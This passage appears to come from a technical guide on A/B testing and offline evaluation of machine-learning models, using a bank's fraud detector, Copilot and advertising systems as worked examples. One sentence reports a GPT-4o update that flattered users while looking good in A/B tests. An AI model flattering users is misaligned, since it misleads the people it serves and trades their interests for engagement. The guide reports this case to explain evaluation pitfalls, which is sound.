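If the bank assigns customers evenly but the groups clearly differ in size, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. Suppose group A has 200,000 customers and group B has 197,000. The gap is only 1.5%, but chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500,000 experiments.

The missing customers are unlikely to be typical. If B is slow on foreign payments and the log drops slow requests, B's results will leave out many foreign frauds, and B will look better than it is. In a Wikimedia Foundation test, rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to lower results by 15%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that a fault had put between 50% and 100% of the data in the new design's group, instead of a steady 50%.

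Such mismatches are common. Microsoft reports them in about 6% of its own experiments, and says they used to occur in about 10% of the LinkedIn experiments that analysed only users who met some condition. Known causes include errors in assigning users, according to lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes*.

A chi-squared test detects a mismatch by comparing the number of customers in each group with the number expected. If it finds one, the team should find the cause and rerun the experiment, since removing customers from the larger group would not restore the ones missing from the smaller. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) also recommends A/A tests, in which both groups get the same model. If A/A tests find significant differences much more often than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the assignment, the log or the analysis.

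#### Stopping early

Checking the result every day and stopping as soon as it is significant makes a false positive more likely. With two equally good models and 18 daily checks, the chance rises from 5% to nearly 25%. Stopping this way also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the result often becomes significant when random variation has inflated the measured difference. An experiment that ended on an unplanned date, just after its result became significant, is a warning sign of this practice.

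The simplest remedy is to set the experiment's length in advance. The bank can still stop early if the model appears to be causing harm, since wrongly abandoning a good model usually does less damage than continuing with a dangerous one.

If the bank wants the option of ending the experiment early because of a good result, it can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for repeated checks. Some commercial tools do this automatically, but their results need careful interpretation. In one of the button experiments, the testing platform Optimizely reported a p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if the designs performed equally) of 0.08, while the fixed-length analysis gave 0.20. Kohavi and colleagues also saw the platform's reported confidence rise and fall during the test, although its documentation led users to expect only increases.

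#### Many metrics

LinkedIn monitors hundreds of metrics in each experiment. Checking many metrics makes a good result by chance more likely, just as trying many versions on one test set does. If a new model changes none of 20 independent metrics, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. A report that focuses on one unexpected metric and gives little detail on the planned one may have this problem.

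Choosing a single main metric in advance prevents most of the false positives that come from testing many metrics. For the other metrics, the team can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of metrics, or treat a surprising result as an idea to test in the next experiment.

Even a single metric can mislead if most new versions are no better. Kohavi and colleagues cite a median success rate of 10% across several organisations. If 10 of 100 new versions are truly better, experiments with 80% power will detect about 8 of them. Of the other 90, about 2 will appear better by chance. About 22% of the apparent successes are then false, even if the team does everything correctly.

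#### Novelty effects

Users may click on something because it is new, or avoid it because they miss the old version. Both effects fade, so the difference between the two groups shrinks from day to day. The team can see this by plotting results by the number of days since each user first encountered the new model. Xu and colleagues recommend running the experiment for more than a week when this happens.

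In fraud detection, model B may do well at first because thieves have adapted to model A, then lose some of its advantage as they learn what B blocks. They have little reason to learn this during a small experiment, so the loss might come only after full release.

#### Users affecting one another

An A/B experiment assumes that the model one customer gets does not affect another customer's outcome. If model B blocks a gang's first few cards, the gang might concentrate on other cards, most of which are still on model A. Missed fraud would then fall in B's group and rise in A's. This would make B look better than it is, because after full release the gang would have no cards on A to move to.

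The effect of interaction between customers in A and B is hard to see in the final comparison. One sign is that A's results change when B's share grows, even though A has not changed. The usual remedy is to assign whole clusters to A or B, such as countries or groups of customers who use the same shops, so that most of the interaction stays within a cluster. There are fewer clusters than customers, so the result is less precise.

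Another remedy, the switchback experiment, puts everyone on A for one period and on B for the next. Effects can carry over between periods, as when a user sees a product under one algorithm and buys it under the other (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025, *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*). A bank can handle fraud reports that arrive weeks later by assigning each fraud to the period in which the payment was made, but a thief's response to B could easily last into A's next period.

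#### Short-term gains that hide long-term harm

A shop that sends more notifications may get more visits this week but lose customers over the next year. A two-week experiment would measure only the extra visits. In a related case in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although the update had looked good in A/B tests.

To check for harm that appears later, a team can keep a small holdout group on the old model after releasing the new one to everyone else. LinkedIn, for example, might hold back 5% of users for more than a month. Xu and colleagues recommend this only when the team has a clear question, because LinkedIn learned nothing from most of its long holdouts. Guardrail metrics that respond early, such as how many users turn off notifications, offer partial protection with less effort.

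### When both models learn from the same data

Many models retrain every day or every few minutes. During an A/B experiment, both models usually train on data from both groups, so each learns from the other's decisions. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) argues that the experiment therefore doesn't show how either model would perform alone.

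Suppose B lets through a few randomly chosen payments that it flags as suspicious, so that the bank can find out whether they are fraudulent. Each fraud among them counts against B. If both models train on the pooled data, A gets the same new labels without those frauds counting against it. The experiment therefore makes B look worse than it is, and if the bank rejects B, A loses the labels that were helping it.

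Jeunen demonstrated the effect in a simulation. Several algorithms each made two million choices among 11 items, whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. Some were greedy, always choosing the item with the best record so far, while others also explored items whose click rates were less certain. With pooled data, the greedy algorithms did very well because they could use what the others had discovered. When each algorithm learned only from its own choices, an exploring method called Thompson sampling was clearly the best, and another exploring method moved from worst to second best. The simulation was deliberately simple, so it shows that pooling can reverse a ranking but not how often this happens in practice.

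*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also provides some field evidence, from an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users. The new algorithm promoted recently published content in the countries that got it. Users in the other countries also began to see and watch more of that content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the first group. This suggests that the old algorithm had learned from data generated under the new one, although the analysis was a before-and-after comparison and can't rule out every other cause.

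Whether pooling reverses the result seems to depend on why one model is worse. Li and colleagues prove for several simple algorithms that a greedy model can wrongly win, because pooling supplies the exploration it lacks. If the worse model explores too much, pooling leaves the ranking unchanged. They also propose a check that fits a staged release. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the experiment may have picked the wrong model.

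Pooling can also hide a gain. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format at the games company Roblox. Experiments before its release found no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement. By then, game creators had changed their thumbnails to suit the format, and the recommendation algorithm may have learned from the new clicks. They give no figures, and an improvement found after release could have other causes. Zheng and Zhao suggest including a stage with half of the users on each model, which is closer to full release than a 5% test.

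#### Ways to reduce the problem

The bank could train both models on the same earlier data and then freeze them. This compares two fixed models fairly but doesn't show which learns better. Freezing them is also only a partial fix if they share inputs that keep changing. For example, both may use each shop's recent fraud rate, which depends on what both of them block.

Alternatively, each model could train only on its own group's data. Jeunen notes that companies seldom do this because a single shared log is simpler and gives every model more data. If B received 5% of traffic, it would have a twentieth of the data it would have after full release. Brennan and colleagues warn that having less data may hurt one model more than the other, introducing a new bias. Making the two groups the same size reduces this bias. The remaining users then stay on the old model and are left out of the analysis.

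Other methods keep only part of the other group's data, or give it less weight. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) estimates how likely a record is to have come from each group and weights the training data accordingly. In simulations, this reduced the bias.

A recent test on live traffic used a simpler filter. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, work at a company that bids in automatic auctions to show online advertisements. For each auction that A won, they calculated what B would have done, and left the record out of B's training data if B would have chosen a very different advertisement or bid much less. To measure the bias, they first gave B all the traffic for two days and saved that version as a reference. They next ran A and B together for two days, trained four versions of B on different selections of the resulting data, and compared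 them with the reference for three days:

| Training data for B | Cost per click | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, from B alone | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| All data from both models | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Only B's own share | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Filtered by bid | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Filtered by bid and advertisement | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The aim was to match the reference, not to minimize cost. The filtered versions came closest, but the intervals are so wide that chance could explain much of the difference, and the test covered only one advertiser. In all ten repetitions of Oh and colleagues' simulation, the best filter kept only about a fifth of A's records and beat both full pooling and full separation. The best filter differed between the simulation and the live test, so other companies would have to find their own.

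### Faster alternatives

#### Variance reduction

The number of users an experiment needs is proportional to the variance of the metric, so halving the variance halves that number. One method, CUPED, reduces the variance by using each user's behaviour before the experiment. Someone who visited a site 50 times last month will probably visit often this month under either model, so the analysis subtracts the part of the result that past behaviour predicts. If r is the correlation between past and present behaviour, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value. A correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half. Microsoft's researchers reported roughly the same reduction for the Bing search engine when they introduced the method in 2013.

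CUPED doesn't help with new users, who have no history. It would hardly help with missed fraud either, because few victims were also victims the month before.

The bank can do better by looking only at payments on which the models disagree. If it runs both models on every payment in the experiment, as in the shadow test, it finds about 1,000 disagreements for every million payments. A would miss 27% of these payments as frauds, and B would miss 17%. The rule of 16 now gives:

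n ≈ 16 × 0.17 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 270 disagreements in each group

With 5% of traffic, each group has 50 disagreements a day, so this takes between five and six days instead of 18. It is faster because, as in the paired offline test, it leaves out the cases that both models treat alike. The label delay stays the same. The bank has to identify disagreements in exactly the same way in both groups, or it will create a sample ratio mismatch of the kind that was common at LinkedIn.

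#### Interleaving

A search engine or recommender can compare two models by interleaving, which means showing each user a single list that mixes results from both. The models take turns adding their next-best item, and the team counts which model's items get more clicks. Each user chooses between the two models' results, so differences between users matter much less. Netflix reported in 2017 that interleaving could identify the better of two ranking algorithms with less than a hundredth of the users that its most sensitive A/B metric needed.

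Interleaving works only for lists. The payment detector either blocks a payment or doesn't, so there is nothing to mix. Interleaving also measures which items people prefer at that moment, not whether they come back next month. A model that is good because its whole list is varied may lose that advantage when its items are mixed with another model's. Teams therefore often use interleaving to choose a few promising models and an A/B experiment to make the final decision.

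#### Bandits

During the test, a bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward whichever model seems better while still trying the others, which reduces the harm from testing bad versions. In the theory Li and colleagues use, the total loss from wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices made if the algorithm balances trying models and exploiting the best one well, whereas under a fixed equal split it grows in proportion to that number.

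Bandits suit decisions with quick feedback and many options, such as choosing among 20 headlines. They don't suit tests where the metric is missed fraud, because the algorithm would make choices for weeks before the first reliable labels arrived. Changing each variant's share of traffic also complicates the analysis. If B gets most of its traffic in December, when fraud is higher, a simple average will make it look worse than it is. If the main purpose is to measure the size of an effect, a fixed equal split gives a more precise estimate.

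### When an A/B experiment is the wrong tool

An A/B experiment with few users can detect only large effects. Suppose a company sells software to 2,000 people, half of whom return each week. With 1,000 people in each group, the rule of 16 gives a smallest detectable effect of 4 × 0.5 ÷ √1,000, or about 6 percentage points. Most improvements are smaller than that. A significant result from such a test probably exaggerates the improvement, because a small effect is unlikely to pass the threshold unless chance inflates it. The company would learn more from a good offline test, in which both models handle the same cases, and from watching some of its users at work.

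A/B experiments are also poorly suited to detecting rare but severe harm. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations and a new version does so twice, each group would need about 24 million conversations for the team to detect the difference. By then, dozens of people would have received dangerous advice in a test they may never have agreed to join. The team should instead test for such failures using difficult cases written by experts, and design the rest of the product to limit the damage.

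Some outcomes take too long to measure during an experiment. A bank comparing two models for approving five-year loans can't wait five years for the result, because it will have replaced both models by then. It can use missed payments in the first six months as a proxy metric if past loans show a strong link between early missed payments and later default. But the link may not hold for the new model, particularly if it approves kinds of borrower that the old one refused.

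## Predicting live results from offline data

The bank's A/B experiment needed 18 days of traffic and then a 60-day wait for fraud reports. Most teams can't do that for every idea, so they try to predict live results from data they already have. They can reweight the live system's logged decisions to estimate what a new model would have achieved. They can also check past A/B experiments to see which offline scores rose when the live results did.

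### Reweighting logged decisions

Model A's log never records which of its blocked payments were honest, so a bigger log doesn't solve the selective-labels problem from the shadow test.

The solution is exploration, which means that the live system deliberately takes some actions at random. For each decision, it logs:

- the inputs, x
- the action it took, a
- the probability with which it chose that action, p
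- the outcome, r, once this is known

The inverse-propensity estimate of a new model's average outcome is then:

estimate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of r ÷ p over the decisions where the new model would also have chosen a

N is the number of logged decisions, including those the sum leaves out. p is also called the propensity. Dividing by p gives an action with a 1% probability a weight of 100, which is the same correction as for a sampled test set.

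The estimate is correct on average if the system had some chance of taking every action the new model would choose. One log can be used to test many models, including ones nobody had thought of when the team collected it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system built for this kind of logging and says that the data needed for 21 A/B tests could evaluate a billion decision rules. That figure is theoretical and assumes that every action gets a reasonable share of the random choices.

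### A week of payments with 1% let through

Suppose the bank lets through a random 1% of the payments that A flags, and runs B in shadow during the same week. It counts the frauds that got through and weights them to estimate how many B would have missed:

| Payments | Frauds that got through | Weight | Frauds B would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by neither model | 2,300 | 1 | 2,300 |
| Flagged only by A | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
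| Flagged only by B | 1,900 | Not needed | 0, since B would block them |
| Flagged by both | 86 | Not needed | 0, since B would block them |

B would miss 3,500 frauds a week. Without the random releases, A would have missed 2,300 + 1,900 = 4,200, so B would catch an estimated 700 more frauds a week.

That estimate depends heavily on the 12 released frauds. If there had happened to be 16, the gain would have been only 300. Each of the 1,200 frauds that only A flags adds (1 ÷ p) − 1 to the variance, so:

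SE = √(1,200 × (1 ÷ 0.01 − 1)) = √118,800 ≈ 345

The gain is about two standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 1,380. With a second week of data, the gain would be about 2.9 standard errors, similar to what the 18-day A/B experiment was designed for. The bank would still have to wait 60 days for the fraud reports.

The drawback is that the bank knowingly lets some fraud through. Of the 21,000 payments that A flags in a week, the bank releases about 210, and 98 of these are fraudulent. This raises missed fraud by 2.3%, from 4,200 payments to 4,298. The other 112 are honest payments that A would have blocked, so those customers benefit.

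As with the A/B experiment, the bank could learn more without admitting more fraud by concentrating on the payments where the models disagree, here the 3,500 that A flags and B does not. Releasing 8% of them would admit 96 frauds, but the standard error would fall from 345 to about 117. However, the bank couldn't use this log to judge a later model C that would let through some of the payments that both A and B flag.

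How much exploration is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad choice does. On the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, where a poor choice loses a click, Agarwal and colleagues' system chose a story at random 33% of the time. In an A/B test on one part of the page, the system still got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering.

### Actions the old model never took

The method fails without warning if B would take an action that had no chance of appearing in the log. Suppose the bank considers it too risky to release any payment above $5,000, and 250 of the 1,200 frauds that only A flags are that large. The log can't include any of these as released payments, so the formula estimates 950 frauds instead of 1,200, and B's gain appears to be 950 instead of 700. Collecting more data wouldn't correct this error, but it would make the bank more confident in the wrong number.

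The team can detect this by calculating how often the new model chooses an action whose logged probability was zero. It should then limit its conclusions to the remaining cases. If B had a new option, such as texting the cardholder before deciding, A's log would contain no data on how customers respond to it.

Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. If the bank released only 0.1% of flagged payments, each released payment would have a weight of 1,000 and the standard error would be almost 1,100 frauds. Some teams therefore cap the weights. *AutoOffAB* (Wu, 2024), a proposal for automating such estimates, also lists a version that caps the weights and then normalises them, which usually means dividing by their total instead of by N. Both versions reduce random error but add some bias. In the original payment example, a cap of 50 would halve the standard error but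 count only 600 of the 1,200 frauds, so the added bias would outweigh the reduction in random error. Capping works better when only a few records have extreme weights.

Probabilities are also small when there are many options. Ten search results can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so a random order will almost never match the new model's. A chatbot has even more possible replies. A team could still use the method to choose among three prompts, because each can have a substantial probability.

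### Getting the probabilities right

Because the estimate divides by p, a small error in a small probability changes it considerably. If the bank logs a probability of 1% but a fault causes it to release only 0.8% of flagged payments, the estimate falls from 1,200 frauds to about 960, and B's gain appears to be 940.

*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes checking the probabilities as one of the most critical steps, and the researchers' checks revealed faults in earlier versions of their data. The simplest check compares how often each action occurred with how often it should have. At a release rate of 1%, the bank should release about 180 to 240 of the 21,000 flagged payments. If the actual rate were 0.8%, it would release about 168, so a week's data would probably expose the fault.

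Agarwal and colleagues describe two other ways in which such logs go wrong, besides inputs that change after the decision:

- A later step overrides the choice. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a log that pairs the editors' story with the algorithm's probability is wrong.
- Some outcomes arrive sooner than others. Quick clicks on sensational headlines can make those stories look better than they are until the slower clicks come in.

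Their system therefore records the inputs, action and probability at the moment of the decision. It then waits the same amount of time for every outcome (ten minutes at MSN) before using the record.

### The doubly robust version

The doubly robust estimate reduces the random error by adding a second model, which predicts the outcome of each action. For every decision, the team starts with the predicted outcome of the new model's action. If the live system happened to take that same action, the team adds a correction:

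correction = (actual outcome − predicted outcome) ÷ p

The estimate is the average of these sums over all N decisions.

For the 3,500 payments that only A flags, suppose the second model's fraud probabilities add up to 1,050. Among the 35 payments that the bank released, they add up to 10.5, but 12 were fraudulent. The estimated number of frauds is:

1,050 + 100 × (12 − 10.5) = 1,200

The weight of 100 now multiplies only the prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the outcomes themselves. Even if the second model predicted 34% for every payment, the standard error would fall from 345 to about 280. If better predictions reduced the sum of squared errors to 500, the standard error would be about 220.

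The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. If the probabilities are right, the corrections cancel any bias in the predictions, and if the predictions are right on average, the corrections average zero whatever the weights are. There are no corrections where A never acted, so the estimate there depends entirely on the predictions. The bank would be guessing about payments above $5,000 from data on smaller ones.

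### A test on a search engine

Li and colleagues tested the inverse-propensity estimate on a commercial search engine's spelling correction. A person grading the results can't tell whether someone who types "CCN" wants the news channel CNN or really means CCN, so users' clicks give better evidence.

For a small share of its users during one week in late 2013, the search engine chose partly at random which corrected versions of a query to use. It always included the version it considered best, so the results stayed reasonable. It included each of the others with a probability between 10% and 90%, favouring those with better scores. This produced about 15 million records.

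In the same week, the team ran a different selection rule live and compared its results with the estimates from the log. The daily click rates matched closely, with no statistically significant difference. The share of clicks at each position on the page and the time users took to click also matched closely. An unweighted average over the matching records was much less accurate.

The team then used estimates from a similar log to choose a new model's settings. In a two-week A/B test, the model significantly improved the click-based measure the team was targeting, but Li and colleagues don't report the size of the gain.

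This is good evidence that the weights work, but the log and the live comparison came from the same week, so the test couldn't show how well an old log predicts later users' behaviour. Wu recommends repeating such estimates automatically on recent logs because products and users change.

### Checking offline scores against past experiments

Many teams can't randomize their system's actions, or have too many possible actions for reweighting to work. They can instead compare the offline scores of past models with those models' results in A/B experiments. A score that predicted live results for past models may also predict them for new ones.

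An early example comes from Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods. *An Ensemble-Based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (Aryafar, Guillory and Hong, 2017) describes how the company A/B tested models with known offline scores, including some that scored worse than the current model. It then looked for the offline measure that best predicted clicks and revenue. AUROC proved reliable, and improvements of more than 1% consistently led to significantly more clicks. The paper doesn't give the number of experiments behind this finding.

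#### Strong agreement in advertising

The Chinese video company Kuaishou found a much closer link between offline scores and live results when it based its offline score on expected revenue. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the models that narrow down a large pool of advertisements before a later model ranks them. For each page view, their score divides the expected revenue of the model's top two advertisements by that of the top two in the live system's ranking.

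They tested models that differed in size, structure, inputs and training, each on at least 5% of traffic. The table gives R², the share of the variation in live revenue that a straight line based on the offline score accounts for:

| Offline score | Later selection stage | Earlier selection stage |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-based score | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| NDCG, which rewards good items near the top | 0.793 | 0.315 |
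| Recall | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| OPA, another ranking score | 0.140 | 0.259 |

The link was weaker at the earlier stage, perhaps because more models supply advertisements there. If one model improves by finding a good advertisement that another has already found, revenue doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues also predicted revenue gains of 0.33% and 0.62% for two larger models. They then ran each model for seven days on 10% of traffic, and the actual gains were 0.38% and 0.69%. These predictions are more convincing than a close fit to past results, although there were only two. It also helps that the company wanted a single outcome, revenue, which its systems already estimated for each advertisement.

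#### Five settings of one model at OTTO

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes an easier way to get a range of offline scores. Working with the German online shop OTTO, Wilm and Normann trained one recommendation model with an adjustable setting. At one end of the setting, the model favoured products that people would click, and at the other, products that they would buy after clicking. For two weeks in 2024, OTTO split its users into five equal groups and gave each group a different setting. The experiment covered about 26.5 million impressions (displays of recommendations).

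The offline score for clicks was Recall@20, the share of cases in which the product a user clicked next was among the model's top 20. A 1% increase in this score was associated with about 0.9% more clicks per impression and about 0.2% fewer purchases per click, so more products were sold overall. A team that looked only at purchases per click would have rejected a change that increased sales.

OTTO had enough impressions to measure each setting precisely, but it tested only five settings, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. As the setting moved towards clicks, Recall@20 rose and the score for purchases fell, so almost any measure that changed steadily across the settings would have appeared to predict the results. The analysis also treated impressions as independent, although OTTO assigned whole users to groups, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. OTTO can use the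 experiment to decide how to adjust this model, but it is weaker evidence about a model with new inputs or a different structure.

### GitHub Copilot: 20 candidates tested both ways

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), gives the most detailed recent comparison. Copilot suggests code while a developer types. It used three separate models to complete the current line, suggest nearby changes and suggest changes further away. The teams wanted one model to do all three jobs. In the first phase they combined nearby and distant changes, and in the second they added completion.

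They used five offline benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it does | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Replays recorded coding sessions and grades the suggestions, using examples that people labelled bad, acceptable or good | Points for useful suggestions, and share of bad ones avoided |
| Augmented HumanEval | Removes part of a program, has the model fill the gap and runs tests on the result | Share of programs that pass |
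| Output View Kind | Counts each form of suggestion, and how often the model suggests nothing | None; it describes output, not quality |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Has a language model judge new suggestions in situations where a developer's response to an earlier model is known | Ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions, as judged |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | Checks 19 situations based on earlier failures | Number passed |

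#### From training to live users

The teams saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and first tested each copy on the benchmark that took the fewest resources to run, the 19 must-have cases. If the copy at step 400 did well, for example, they might also test copies every ten steps from 350 to 450. The best copies went on to the other four benchmarks, then to staff who used them for their own work, and finally to A/B experiments. The first phase produced 14 candidates for live testing from 188 training runs, and the second produced ten from 35.

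In the first phase, two candidates did well on the other benchmarks and in an A/B experiment, but further testing found that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. The teams turned such failures into the must-have test cases. A model can therefore pass both offline and live tests and still have faults that are obvious to its users.

Most of the A/B experiments lasted at least a week. They measured 12 things:

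- suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored per user
- retained characters, meaning the accepted characters that a user had not undone after 30 seconds, and again after five minutes
- the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days
- the time to produce a suggestion and the time to display it
- the amount of text that the model read and wrote
- the share of suggestions that came from a store of earlier results

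A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without significantly worsening any guardrail metric. The teams also looked at the confidence intervals, some of which were very wide. The final model of the first phase cut the time to display a suggestion by 6.8% and the amount of text it wrote by 59%. Dismissals rose by 16%, give or take 19 percentage points, so the increase was not statistically significant but the result was also compatible with a rise of 35%.

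#### Which offline scores agreed with live results

The teams completed full A/B experiments on 20 of the 24 candidates, and compared these results with the offline scores. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether candidates that rank higher on one measure also rank higher on the other:

| Offline score | Live result | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
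| Simulation Tests total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line | Characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Times the model suggested nothing | Characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Must-have cases passed | Characters retained after 5 minutes | Too few scores | 0.06 |

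The Simulation Tests total was meant to reward useful suggestions, but candidates with higher totals had more suggestions dismissed. They also showed more suggestions, so the total may partly have measured how often a model made suggestions. The Pseudo-Online ratio looks the most promising, since candidates with better ratios had fewer dismissals in both phases.

The number of times a model suggested nothing correlated positively with retained characters in the first phase and negatively in the second. Chance could easily explain the change of sign, because each phase had at most ten experiments and both correlations are less than one standard error from zero. Another plausible explanation is that a separate model still supplied completions in the first phase, so little was lost when the new model suggested nothing, whereas in the second phase the new model had to supply everything.

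None of the correlations was significant after the teams corrected for the number of pairs they had tested. Even for the correlation between the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals, the 95% interval in the second phase ran from −0.92 to 0.34. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* therefore treats the results as ideas for improving the benchmarks, not as a reliable way to rank models.

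### Why offline and live results disagree

#### A different objective

An offline score may reward something that users don't want. Li and colleagues give the example of a search for "tom cruise". A person grading the results would naturally rate the actor's official website highly, but people who type that query are more often looking for news.

The live metric can also differ from the real goal. Copilot's retained-characters metric measures how much suggested text users keep, so a model can raise it by writing longer suggestions even if users keep the same share of them. An offline score that rewards short, correct suggestions may then disagree with the live metric even if both are measured correctly.

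#### Only good candidates reach the live test

Teams rarely test a model live if it did badly offline. This makes the offline score look less useful than it is, because it is most useful for removing bad models, and those models have no live results. Suppose the correlation between offline and live results would be 0.7 across all candidates. If teams test only the top tenth by offline score, and the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the tested models will be about 0.37.

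Copilot's candidates had passed several offline stages before they reached users. The analysis also left out four candidates whose experiments the teams had stopped early, usually because the results were clearly getting worse. Including them could have shown whether any offline score predicted the poor live results. Etsy avoided part of this problem by including models it expected to do worse, though this gives some users a worse product.

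#### Interface and speed

An offline benchmark usually scores only the model, but users respond to the whole product. In its first live test against the old pair of models, Copilot's final model increased dismissals by 12% and reduced the characters retained after 30 seconds by 13%. After the teams changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, dismissals were 10% below the old system's, and the drop in retained characters was no longer significant. No offline score of the model could have predicted this difference, because the model itself had not changed.

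Much of this came from one change, which stopped the editor from repeating an ignored suggestion in another form, as it had sometimes done. The change cut dismissals by 22%. In a separate experiment, waiting to show the first part of a suggestion until the rest was ready reduced acceptances by 10%. Slower responses also reduced acceptances. With an older method of speeding up the model, suggestions took 11% longer to appear and users accepted 8% fewer.

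The offline and live tests may also use different baselines. Copilot's final model passed 82.3% of the multi-line programming tests, compared with 75.9% for the model from the first phase. But in the product, that earlier model worked alongside a separate completion model, so the live baseline was the two together. The offline gain was real, but it did not show that the new model could replace both.

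#### Logs shaped by the old model

Stored data contains the situations and outcomes that the old model produced. Kuaishou's revenue-based score gives zero value to any advertisement that the live system dropped before estimating its revenue, so a new model gets no credit for finding a valuable one among them. Copilot's Pseudo-Online Evaluation similarly relies on developers' responses to an earlier model's suggestions, so a language model has to judge how they would have responded to different ones.

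This favours new models that resemble the old one, though exploration reduces the bias.

### How many past experiments are enough

With ten experiments, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to guide a decision. A standard approximation gives the number of experiments needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the 5% level:

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 ÷ arctanh ρ)²

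Here arctanh is a mathematical function that makes the random error of a correlation nearly the same size whatever its true value. A team that tries many pairs of measures needs a stricter threshold and therefore more experiments. The last column shows how often the offline score would pick the better of two candidates, assuming that both kinds of result follow a bell curve:

| True correlation | Experiments for one planned pair | Experiments for 18 pairs | Better candidate picked |
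|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 157 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 52 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 23 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 86% |

About 30 comparable experiments are therefore a reasonable minimum for a moderately useful score. A team can use such a score to decide which candidates to test live, but it can't replace the live test, because the worse of two candidates would score higher a third of the time. Kuaishou's R² of 0.902 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, at which the better candidate would score higher about 90% of the time.

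Noisy A/B results further increase the number of experiments needed. If random error accounts for half of the variation in the measured live effects, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.5, and the team will need 29 experiments instead of 14. In that case, running fewer experiments for longer may be more useful.

The experiments must also be comparable. Copilot's teams analysed their two phases separately because the baseline had changed, which left them with at most ten experiments in each. A team that runs ten a year would need three years to collect 30, and by then its product and users may have changed. OTTO's method of testing one model at several values of a single setting is quicker, but it shows only how results change with that setting.

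Writing down a prediction before each new A/B experiment, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better check than fitting past results. The prediction should include the size of the effect as well as its direction. If only one in ten new versions is a real improvement, a team could get the direction right nine times out of ten by always predicting no improvement.

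## Watching the model after release

Suppose the A/B experiment went well and model B now makes every decision. Fraud reports can take 60 days to arrive, so until then the bank has to detect faults from indirect measures.

In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, detecting changes and sending alerts are mostly automated, but people still choose most of the measures and investigate most of the problems. The difficulties reported most often are finding a fault's cause and gaps in skills and responsibility, followed by deciding what to monitor.

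### Baselines, measures and responses

A monitor compares a live measure with a baseline and sends an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold. Training data is a convenient baseline, but its mix of cases often differs from live traffic, for example because the team kept only one in every 100 honest payments. A period of live use that the team has since checked is better, such as B's first month, once the fraud reports for that month are in.

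A fixed baseline becomes outdated, since almost every measure will differ in December from its June value. A rolling baseline, such as the average for the same weekday over the past eight weeks, adjusts to the seasons but also to a slow decline. The bank can use both and look into any growing gap between them.

The bank needs measures for the data, the model, the infrastructure and the product. For example:

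| Part | Measure | Baseline | Alert if | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Share of payments with no country | Same hour in the past four weeks | Above 2% for 15 minutes | Switch to the backup data feed |
| Model | Payments blocked per day | Same weekday in the past eight weeks | More than 450 above or below | Check recent releases and inputs |
| Infrastructure | Response time of the slowest 1% of payments | Agreed limit of 200 milliseconds | Over the limit for five minutes | Switch to a simpler model |
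| Product | Complaints per 1,000 blocked payments | Same weekday in the past eight weeks | Double the baseline | Have investigators check 50 blocked payments |

The bank should also record why it chose each limit. At several companies in the study by Shankar and colleagues, engineers set limits by hand and then left, and their successors had trouble interpreting those limits. Some teams tried commercial monitoring services instead, but complained that they couldn't interpret or act on the statistics.

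Four of the 18 engineers in that study described service-level objectives, which are minimum standards for a system, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. A system that misses its objective counts as broken, so nobody has to debate whether the result is bad enough to matter. However, an accuracy objective can't give an early warning when labels arrive late.

### Changes in inputs and changes in what they mean

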